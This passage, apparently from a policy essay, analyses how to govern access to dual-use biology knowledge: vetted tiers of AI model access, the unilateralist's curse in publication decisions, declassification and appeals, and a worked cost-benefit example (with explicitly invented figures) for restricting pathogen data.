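Marshall and colleagues propose three levels of access. Models would refuse the most dangerous questions from almost everyone, answer questions about dual-use research for verified scientists, and answer ordinary biology questions for anyone. Most of the benefit would come from the middle level, because filters meant for unverified users hinder professional scientists most when they ask about dual-use research.

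Anthropic now offers vetted users Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Security specialists apply through one programme and life scientists through another, which Anthropic developed with the US government. When the model launched in September, only American organisations could use it, but Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

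The restriction to one country greatly reduces the number of wrongful refusals that vetting can prevent. Suppose professional scientists send 60,000 of the 100,000 harmless requests that the filter would wrongly stop. Vetting all of them would leave 40,000 wrongful refusals. If a third of those scientists worked in the United States and only they could apply, 80,000 would remain.

The scientists left out may include those who most need help, as in the dispute over the bird flu papers. A laboratory in a country with frequent outbreaks might be studying a disease that American drug companies have little reason to work on. If such laboratories have to wait years for access, they may also build their work around open models, which no provider can monitor.

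Weber thinks that advanced AI for biology should be available only to trusted researchers, and that the United States must deny it to scientists in Russia, China and North Korea because those countries continue to develop banned weapons. A provider in California can't inspect laboratories in those countries or rely on their governments to investigate complaints. This is a fair argument for excluding institutions linked to a weapons programme but a weaker one for excluding every scientist in a country, and it doesn't apply to the many countries without such a programme that are also waiting for access.

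Providers could reduce the unfairness by publishing their criteria, accepting checks by trustworthy authorities abroad, and letting people appeal. Anthropic's rules for giving scientists free credits fall well short of this. Anthropic puts each application through a biosecurity assessment, and its decisions are final. That may be acceptable for a gift, but it would be much harder to defend for a tool that scientists needed to compete.

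Checking identity and credentials won't be enough either. The bird flu researcher seemed to work at a credible institution and might have passed such a check if Anthropic had served the researcher's country. Anthropic therefore wants to combine vetting with records of how people use the model. Many companies object to leaving these records with an AI provider, because the records could reveal unpublished research. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers store the records on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. That could help a drug company catch a rogue employee, but it would be much less useful against an institute whose managers had approved the dangerous work.

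## Deciding who decides, and when a restriction ends

A dozen people may know a virologist's result before it is published, including co-authors, a university committee, a funder, reviewers and an editor. Some can release it without asking the others, and some can stop its release. The number of people who hold each power can matter as much as how careful they are.

### The unilateralist's curse

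In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

Suppose N people could each release something harmful, and each has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

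P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten people and a 5% chance of error each, P is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The risk is this high even though nobody is selfish or careless and each person judges correctly 95% of the time, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

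The curse is strongest in borderline cases, because few people misjudge an obvious disaster. In the paper's model, people's errors follow a bell curve. If the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the release worthwhile, and there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four people will release the information. If the harm is three times as large, that second chance falls to about 0.5%.

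One of the paper's historical examples is *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, which revealed a mechanism that probably only four governments knew and all had kept secret. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the article did harm. They are surer that Thomas Austin did harm by releasing rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released them, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

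### The same mistake in reverse

Suppose that ten people can each veto a useful and harmless paper, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that somebody blocks it is again about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

American officials face this problem when they try to release old secrets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* explains that the National Archives cannot declassify other agencies' records, even those in its own vaults. It has to send each file back to the agency that created it, which may send parts to several more, and each agency does its own review. The CIA sometimes overrules a release that the State Department has approved. Similarly, the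 wartime Patent Office could lift a secrecy order early only if all the reviewing agencies agreed.

Another reviewer with a veto therefore makes a journal more cautious without making it more accurate. A majority vote can reduce both kinds of error. If the ten people voted and their errors were independent, the chance of six or more being wrong would be about 3 in a million, whether the paper was dangerous or harmless.

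### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

People who disagree about a restriction can start by sharing what they know. But that may not settle the disagreement, which may itself be about whether to tell more people about a dangerous discovery.

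They can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. Before publishing, each person should assume that everyone else who could publish has decided against it, and revise their estimate to reflect that. In one version of the model, a person should act only if the benefit looks greater than about half a standard deviation when two people could act, or a full standard deviation when four could.

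Or they can keep their opinions but defer to the law, to a vote, or to their guess at how a vote would go. Letting the tallest person decide would also lift the curse, because tall people are no more optimistic than others, but the group would have no protection from that person's errors. American biologists left the decision to a group in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 had agreed on guidelines.

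*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in how any kind of agent acts collectively. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, since their second remedy is what fully rational people would do, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up a stronger objection, based on history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have done more good than harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars used to be too deferential, so the curse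 may have pushed them towards the right amount of independence. Scientists today win prizes for originality and may no longer need that push. This is plausible, but they offer no data for it.

Deference can also make a shared mistake harder to correct. If all ten people rely on the same faulty experiment, their vote repeats the error, and anyone who has noticed it gives way to the majority. A 2% chance of such an error makes the vote go wrong at least about 2% of the time, so the figure of 3 in a million no longer applies. The Geneva meeting on the bird flu papers ran this risk because most participants were flu researchers and health officials. A smaller panel that included a security analyst and a vaccine developer might make fewer shared mistakes.

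It is also unclear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those able to act leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought it too dangerous. It also leaves out the millions of people a mistake might kill.

### Comparing the people who could decide

| | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountable to | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
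| Authors | Know the work best, but little about attackers | Need publications for their careers | Employers, funders, colleagues | Their own results |
| Editors | Can consult reviewers, but rarely see intelligence | Gain prestige and income from striking papers | Publishers and readers | Authors in any country, but one journal |
| Expert boards | Combine several fields and may get secret briefings | May share the outlook of their field or their funder | Whoever appoints them | Usually one country, and often advice only |
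| AI companies | See how people use their systems, but seldom who they are | Want sales and may want to slow rivals | Owners, customers, regulators | Users in many countries, but not rival models |
| Governments | Have intelligence, but may lack scientific expertise | Fear blame and may want to hide embarrassments | Voters, legislatures, courts | Their own territory, plus conditions on funding and exports |

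*Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) gives an example of editors' independence. After the federal biosecurity board unanimously approved publication of the paper on the 1918 influenza virus, Donald Kennedy of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

The board's weakness was its ties to the National Institutes of Health, which coordinated it, influenced who sat on it, and funded the kind of research it advised on. In 2014 the agency dismissed the board's remaining original members just as worries about laboratory safety were growing. The government-wide review body created in 2026 is more separate from the funders, but it only makes recommendations to them.

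None of these candidates can settle a question that crosses borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even if every scientist obeys national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears among countries, because the government that thinks best of an experiment is the most likely to allow it. The same problem arises among AI companies with different filters. Agreements between institutions of the same kind can reach further than one country's law. In the early 2000s, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for misuse and seek outside advice on worrying ones. But such an agreement has no legal force and does not stop an author from posting a paper online.

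### Whether scientists or the state should have the last word

Defenders of scientific autonomy cite the benefits of openness and the value of knowledge in itself. Resnik adds that a power to censor can have a chilling effect even if officials never use it.

Evans and colleagues accept that researchers' autonomy matters, but not that it always outweighs other concerns. If a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, publishing the method could be catastrophic. Anyone who insisted that the researchers alone should decide whether to publish would have to value autonomy above any number of deaths. Researchers may also lack the classified information they need to judge the danger.

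But a government that may suppress anything it considers too dangerous can also use danger as an excuse to suppress what it dislikes. Authoritarian governments routinely use this excuse, and Evans and colleagues note that Canada's government under Stephen Harper restricted scientists whose work was relevant to climate policy.

Giving autonomy extra weight in the calculation would not solve this, because scientists would still have to guess how an official would weigh it. Requiring strong evidence of danger before censoring anything would only postpone the uncertainty. Evans and colleagues instead propose two protections from free speech law. The first is a separation of powers, so that the regulator does not depend on politicians who fear the next election. The second is the strict test that American courts apply to laws that restrict speech, which requires a restriction to serve a compelling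 interest, be closely fitted to it, and limit speech no more than necessary. They would apply the strictest test to the most intrusive controls, and they distinguish suppressing information from withdrawing funds.

Preventing a pandemic will always count as a compelling interest, so most of the protection has to come from the other two requirements. The order against Fable 5 might well have failed to meet them, since officials could have tried Amazon's examples on other models first. The separation of powers has a drawback, however, because it leaves voters unable to punish the regulator for either excessive caution or a disaster.

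Evans and colleagues borrow another distinction from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Revolutionary pamphlets and instructions for making bombs from household materials may both lead to violence. People could reasonably accept a ban on the instructions if it were strictly limited to preventing harm, but a ban on the pamphlets would defeat the purpose of free speech. By the same reasoning, a government has a much better case for withholding a method of making a virus more contagious than for withholding the news that one of its laboratories had let such a virus escape.

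### Why restrictions outlast their reasons

Officials have reason to fear disasters more than lost discoveries, and Evans and colleagues add that regulators seldom get credit when protected research succeeds. The imbalance is worse once a restriction is in place, because an official who lifts a predecessor's order becomes responsible for whatever follows, while leaving it alone requires no visible decision.

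Secrecy also hides the evidence that people would need to contest it, whereas a company that objects to a safety rule can at least read the rule. In its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997), a US commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know.

The commission found that agencies had few incentives to declassify records and considered other work more important. More than 1.5 billion pages of records over 25 years old were still secret. About three million officials and contractors' staff could classify information, and they did so an estimated 3.6 million times in 1995. When first deciding whether to classify information, they considered only the damage that disclosure might do. In terms of the threshold rule, they estimated Δp and ignored C and Δq.

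By 2017 the yearly count had reached 49 million, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Almost all of these were derivative decisions, in which someone reuses information that is already secret. Only 58,501 were original decisions to make something secret. The government has published no total since, because agencies' figures were so poor. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes an agency that claimed to have created hundreds of classified documents, most of which turned out to be replies to emails or forwarded copies. Much of the apparent, nearly fourteenfold growth may therefore be growth in email. Volume is still a real problem at the Pentagon, where officials want an easier way to manage a growing amount of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new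 system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

A count of classified documents would also leave out other kinds of secrecy. The Pentagon has asked for a law that would let the defence secretary withhold some sensitive but unclassified records from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

### Reasons, appeals, expiry dates and audits

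When the reason for a restriction is written down, a later official can check whether that reason still holds. But requiring written reasons is not enough. American agencies must already produce classification guides that list what staff should keep secret and why. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides and found faults in eight. Three lacked specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgement.

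Appeals provide the most direct evidence of unnecessary secrecy. In the 2024 fiscal year, the federal appeals panel ruled on 33 documents that agencies had refused to release in full. It released 20 completely and 6 in part, and upheld the agency on 7. These figures show that agencies often defend secrecy that a second group of officials finds unnecessary, but not that most secrets are unjustified, because people choose which refusals to appeal.

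But the panel is very slow. It decided 14 appeals that year, closed 44 others on procedural grounds and received 34 new ones, leaving about 1,200. At that rate it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. One of the 14, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, has a case number from 2014. Under the office's new *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026), an agency must tell the panel about other pending cases that a decision to declassify might affect. This could let one ruling settle several appeals.

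An expiry date requires whoever wants to keep a restriction to justify it. The Moynihan commission proposed that secrecy should end after ten years unless the agency justified it again with a current assessment of the risk, and after 30 years unless release would cause demonstrable harm. Congress largely ignored the proposal. Existing rules provide for automatic review at 25 years, but agencies can obtain exemptions. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) criticizes the continued secrecy of some 9/11 Commission records that the commission wanted released, including a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to presidents. According to *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), the board was still pressing for their release in September 2026, days before the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

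The mass release of wartime patents in 1945 is the best evidence that a deadline can work, but it does not show that a routine expiry date would hold when agencies asked for exceptions.

A restriction can also end when a specified event occurs. The withheld sequence of botulinum toxin H appeared in 2015, after tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. Evans and colleagues see this as a milder form of censorship because it had an end. But the secrecy had hindered the search for an antitoxin, which delayed the event that was supposed to end the restriction. A restriction that depends on an event therefore needs a final date as well.

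Few institutions publish their error rates, so there is hardly any evidence on them. Anthropic reported how many fewer biology requests its revised filter diverted, but not how many dangerous ones it missed. A regulator could have a separate panel decide a random sample of its cases again without seeing the first decisions, then publish how often the panel was stricter and how often it was more lenient. A high rate of disagreement would show that the rule was unclear, though not which decisions were right.

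Outside auditors can find faults, though not always the important ones. The oversight office found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it inspected in 2024. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the error rate is a poor measure of how many documents should have been public. The inspections more usefully showed that one agency had four officials with the power to create new secrets, none of whom had used it in nearly 15 years. Removing that power would have almost no effect on the agency.

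The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes rewarding staff who successfully challenge a classification and fining the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify. This would correct the present incentives to overclassify, but an official who could be fined for keeping too much secret, and faced no penalty for a harmful release, would have a reason to release dangerous material.

### The case against easy lifting

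Frequent review can bring back the unilateralist's curse. If a journal withholds a dangerous method and a panel reconsiders it every year, with an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing it each time, the chance of a wrongful release within ten reviews is about 40%. A single mistake is enough, because the method can't be made secret again once it is published.

Requiring two independent panels to agree before release would cut the chance of a wrongful release to 0.25% at each review and about 2.5% over ten years. If the method had become harmless, and each panel had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the two-panel rule would block its release about 10% of the time. That mistake would delay release by a year, until the panels could correct it at the next review. It is therefore reasonable to require two approvals before lifting a restriction on information that could cause mass death. The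 requirement would be excessive for a minor secret and would help little if both panels relied on the same poor evidence.

Officials can usually reimpose a funding ban, and a company can usually reimpose limits on its AI service, so these restrictions can safely lapse on a fixed date unless someone justifies renewing them. If a restriction covers a method that nobody could take back once released, the date should require a new decision instead of triggering an automatic release. That decision should be made by reviewers who would not have to admit a mistake of their own to lift the restriction.

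## A worked decision: who may have data on how viruses change

In February 2026, researchers proposed limits on access to some new data about dangerous viruses, because AI developers could use it to train models that help design worse viruses. The proposal specifies what governments would restrict, who would decide, and how a scientist could appeal. That is enough detail to work through the decision from evidence to choice, although some of the numbers have to be invented.

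### Five tiers of data

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed a tiered system that would restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost everything else open. After a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, more than 100 researchers had already endorsed an appeal for controls on access to data, but the tiers are the smaller group's own suggestion. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by many of the same people, describes them in detail.

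| Tier | Data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | People with accredited identities |
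| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause illness, evade immunity or resist treatment | People with approval for a particular use, inside a secure system |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | People who pass screening in advance, inside a secure system |

In the secure systems, called trusted research environments, scientists send their programs to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Medical researchers in England already study patients' records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform. Training a large AI model inside such a system would need far more computing power, and a developer who used the most hazardous data could not take the finished model away.

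The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. They could still matter for tiers 3 and 4, which mostly cover functional data (measurements that link a change in a virus to a change in what the virus does). *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies the shortage of such data as a current barrier to more capable models.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would also bind privately funded scientists, unlike the American funding ban of July 2026. A lead researcher would classify a data set before collecting it, and a committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want the deadline and the right to appeal because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide,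 and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak. According to the summary of *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), the group told Lawfare that most high-tier data comes from the United States, so an American law would reach much of it.

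The plan's drafting has two weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies for asking scientists whether they "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result, but define their own tiers by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They expect the Board to replace this wording with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Tier 1 is also much broader than the rest of the plan, because it includes the ordinary genomes that health agencies share to track outbreaks. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics.

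### Models trained without viruses

The best-known evidence for controlling data comes from Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of a DNA sequence. Its developers deliberately left viruses that infect people and other complex organisms out of the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

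Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses. It became better at predicting the sequences of other viruses. It also did better than a copy given extra training on viruses of bacteria, so the improvement came from the kind of data and not just from more training. The model could also pick out variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, but only slightly better than chance. It scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

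Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had included the viruses from the start. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a different family of models, which work with proteins, by training versions with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins lowered performance on them, hardly affected performance on other proteins, and made more difference in larger models. But further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. AISI, the British government institute that took part in the study, calls the method "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" in its summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

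This is a good argument for controlling the data itself. Leaving virus data out of an openly released model's training achieves little if anyone can download that data and train the model on it. The models also learned about each virus family mainly from data on that family, so restricting data on a few families would probably do little harm to a model's other uses.

But these experiments withheld sequences, which belong in tier 1 and are mostly public already, while the plan's strictest controls are for functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive, and say they would have to revise the tiers if sequences turned out to be enough. About three-quarters of the loss in the largest protein model came from a single virus family, so the evidence for other families is weaker. Maiwald and colleagues also measured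 skill at predicting viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet converts that skill into a measure of harm. A decision-maker can therefore be fairly confident that withholding data makes some models worse at virology, but can't tell from these tests how much it improves safety.

### Four options for one data set

Suppose a laboratory plans to measure how thousands of changes to a virus affect its behaviour, and the results would fall into one of the top tiers. The figures that follow are invented. Publishing the data openly would save 40 lives a year through better drugs and vaccines, but would add R expected deaths a year through misuse and accidents. R is the yearly chance that the data leads to a catastrophe, multiplied by the number of people the catastrophe would kill.

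Vetted access would let approved scientists anywhere use the data, while closure would restrict it to the laboratory and a few government scientists. The laboratory could also decide not to produce the data, or a funding ban could prevent it from doing so.

| Option | Benefit kept | Risk kept | Net lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | 100% | 100% | 40 − R |
| Vetted access | 95% | 20% | 38 − 0.2R |
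| Closure | 40% | 5% | 16 − 0.05R |
| Not making the data | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Vetted access saves 2 fewer of the 40 lives than open publication but prevents 0.8R deaths, so it is better if R exceeds 2.5 (2 ÷ 0.8). Closure saves 22 fewer lives than vetted access but prevents another 0.15R deaths, so it is better than vetted access only if R exceeds about 147. Above R = 320, the data does more harm than good even under closure.

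| Best option | Expected deaths a year from open data (R) | Yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Below 2.5 | Below 2.5 in 10 million |
| Vetted access | 2.5 to 147 | Up to about 1.5 in 100,000 |
| Closure | 147 to 320 | Up to 3.2 in 100,000 |
| Not making the data | Above 320 | Above 3.2 in 100,000 |

### A probability nobody knows

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, has argued that the worst case is worth preventing even if nobody is sure when it might happen. Pannu told Axios, for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI would be able to do. This argument is a reason to take R seriously, but it doesn't help decide whether R is 2 or 200, and nobody can estimate R to within a factor of ten.

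How much that matters depends on where the uncertainty falls. Someone who is confident that R lies between 10 and 100 doesn't need a more precise estimate, because vetted access is best throughout that range. A range of 50 to 500 also spans a factor of ten, but the best option within it could be any of three, depending on the value of R.

| R | Open | Vetted | Closed | Not made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
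| 1 | **39** | 37.8 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | **36** | 15.5 | 0 |
| 100 | −60 | **18** | 11 | 0 |
| 250 | −210 | −12 | **3.5** | 0 |
| 1,000 | −960 | −162 | −34 | **0** |

The table gives net lives saved a year, with the best option in bold. Vetting data that should have been open loses at most 2 lives a year, while publishing data that needed vetting loses 78 if R is 100. So with these inputs, vetted access is a sensible choice for someone who suspects R is small but can't show it.

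Averaging the estimates can give a misleading answer. Suppose three advisers put R at 1, 10 and 1,000, and the decision-maker gives them equal weight. The average is 337, which counts against making the data, although only one adviser's figure would do so on its own. Before accepting the result, the decision-maker should find out what the highest estimate is based on, because it almost entirely determines the result.

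The median forecast that Parry and colleagues collected, a 0.3% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, provides a rough check. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, the expected toll from all causes would be 300 deaths a year. An increase of less than 1% from this one data set would justify vetting. The data set would have to raise the toll by almost half to justify closure, and more than double it to justify not making the data. But if one in a hundred of those outbreaks killed 10 million, the expected toll would be about 600, and a smaller proportional increase would justify the stricter options.

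### Changing the inputs

The choice depends only on the ratio of R to the benefit. If open data saves B lives a year, open publication is best when R is below B/16, vetted access when R is between B/16 and about 3.7B, and closure when R is between about 3.7B and 8B. These boundaries shift with the shares of benefit and risk that each option keeps, which are also uncertain.

| Change to the example | Open is best below | Vetted is best up to | Closure is best up to |
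|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 147 | 320 |
| Vetted access keeps 60% of the risk | 5 | 40 | 320 |
| Open data saves 240 lives a year | 15 | 880 | 1,920 |
| Vetted access keeps 70% of the benefit | 15 | 80 | 320 |
| Vetted access keeps 60% of the risk and 70% of the benefit | 25 | Never best | 320 |

If approved users pass the data on, vetted access removes less of the risk and is the best choice over a narrower range. People who say "the data will get out anyway" may also mean that another laboratory will publish the same results. But if there is an 80% chance that a foreign laboratory will soon do so, the decision matters only in the other 20% of cases. The benefits and risks at stake shrink by the same proportion, so the boundaries between the options don't move.

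However, running costs become more important. If the vetting system costs the equivalent of one life a year, it is worth having only when R exceeds 3.75 if no other laboratory will publish, or 8.75 if there is an 80% chance that one will. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the plan can work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules.

**Faster vaccines.** *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* credits large shared data sets with speeding up the development of drugs and vaccines for future pandemics. Suppose a natural pandemic kills a million people every 50 years, an average of 20,000 a year, and open data would cut that toll by 1%. That would save another 200 lives a year, raising the total from 40 to 240 and every boundary sixfold. If R were 10, the best choice would change from vetted access to open publication.

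Speed matters most at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Vaccine developers were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. For that to happen under the new plan, a panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how bad the outbreak would be, and the panel might not yet have met.

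Suppose that during an outbreak the data would save 4,000 lives in one year, and that vetting delays would lose 20% of them. Opening the data would then save 800 more lives that year and add 0.8R deaths, so officials looking only at that year should open it if R is below 1,000. But they can't close it again afterwards. If the data stays dangerous for 20 years, opening it saves another 2 lives in each of the next 19, for a total of 838, and adds 16R deaths over the 20 years. Officials should then open the data only if R is below about 52.

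R may well be lower for a virus that is already spreading, since an attacker gains little by releasing it again. The plan could therefore open data on the outbreak virus automatically, without waiting for a panel, and keep restricting data on its relatives.

**Exclusion.** The 95% figure is probably the most generous assumption in the example. Some scientists would wait months for approval, and some would never apply. Secure systems with enough computing power for AI are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, which could charge users for its running costs. The fees might still deter small laboratories, and laboratories in poorer countries may find it harder to prove who they are.

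Career incentives are another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), from the same blog, discusses NTI's similar plan for vetted access to biological AI tools. Its writer, who sits on promotion committees, says most such committees would not value a restricted-access tool as much as they now value openly released software. Scientists who expect the same treatment for restricted data may choose other projects.

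If vetting keeps less than about half of the benefit, it is not the best option at any value of R. Vetted access is still best for some values of R if it keeps only 70% of the benefit, or if it leaves 60% of the risk, but if it does both, either open publication or closure is always better. A supporter of vetted access therefore has to show that the system would be both reasonably secure and easy to use.

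### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, gives a different answer because it doesn't use R. If the data exists, the worst outcome is a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, however few scientists have access. Data that nobody makes can't cause that catastrophe, so maximin favours not making it, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion.

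If the laboratory has already made the data and can't reliably destroy it, maximin favours open publication. Every remaining option then has a worst outcome of 10 million deaths minus the lives the data saves, and open publication saves the most lives.

The answer also depends on which disasters the decision-maker considers. Suppose the worst natural pandemic would kill 50 million people without the data, or 45 million if vaccine developers had it. If the decision-maker considers disasters one at a time, these are now the worst outcomes of the two choices, so maximin favours making and publishing the data. Gardiner's conditions for using maximin probably don't hold here anyway, for the same reasons as in Selgelid's flu example.

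A more useful worst-case approach is to take the highest estimate of R that the evidence can support and choose the best option for that estimate. If it is 100, the best option is vetted access, as it is for a central estimate of 10. If it is 1,000, the best option is not to make the data. This method accounts for how much each option reduces the risk, but the result depends heavily on which high estimates the decision-maker considers credible.

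### What to record

Suppose the decision-maker's best guess is R = 20. Vetted access would then save a net 34 lives a year, compared with 20 for open publication and 15 for closure, so the decision-maker chooses vetted access. The decision-maker can work out in advance how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, before another option became better.

| What to record | Input it helps to check | When to reconsider |
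|---|---|---|
| Waiting times, refusals and appeals, by country and type of institution | Benefit kept by vetted access (95%) | Below 60% |
| Leaks, and equivalent data that others publish | Risk kept by vetted access (20%) | Above 90% |
| Drugs, vaccines and discoveries that relied on the data | Benefit of open data (40 lives a year) | Above 320 or below about 5 |
| How much AI models improve with the data, and whether public data has the same effect | R (20 deaths a year) | Below 2.5 or above 147 |

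A year of records could show whether vetting was keeping most of the benefit, but could hardly show whether R was 20 or 200. Application records would also miss everyone who decided not to apply. The laboratory could estimate their number by publishing a similar but harmless data set openly and comparing how many people used each. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest detecting leaks by planting fake records that would reveal a breach if someone used them.

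The decision-maker should also write down who estimated R, what range they considered plausible, what evidence they used, and who disagreed. A later reviewer could then change one input without starting again. For example, if a new test showed that public sequences gave an AI model the same ability, the reviewer could lower R and see whether vetting was still worthwhile.

How the laboratory provides access also affects which decisions it can reverse. It can always make data public after first limiting it to vetted users, but it can't take back copies those users have downloaded. If they have worked only inside a secure system, the laboratory can still end their access, though it can't erase what they have learned.
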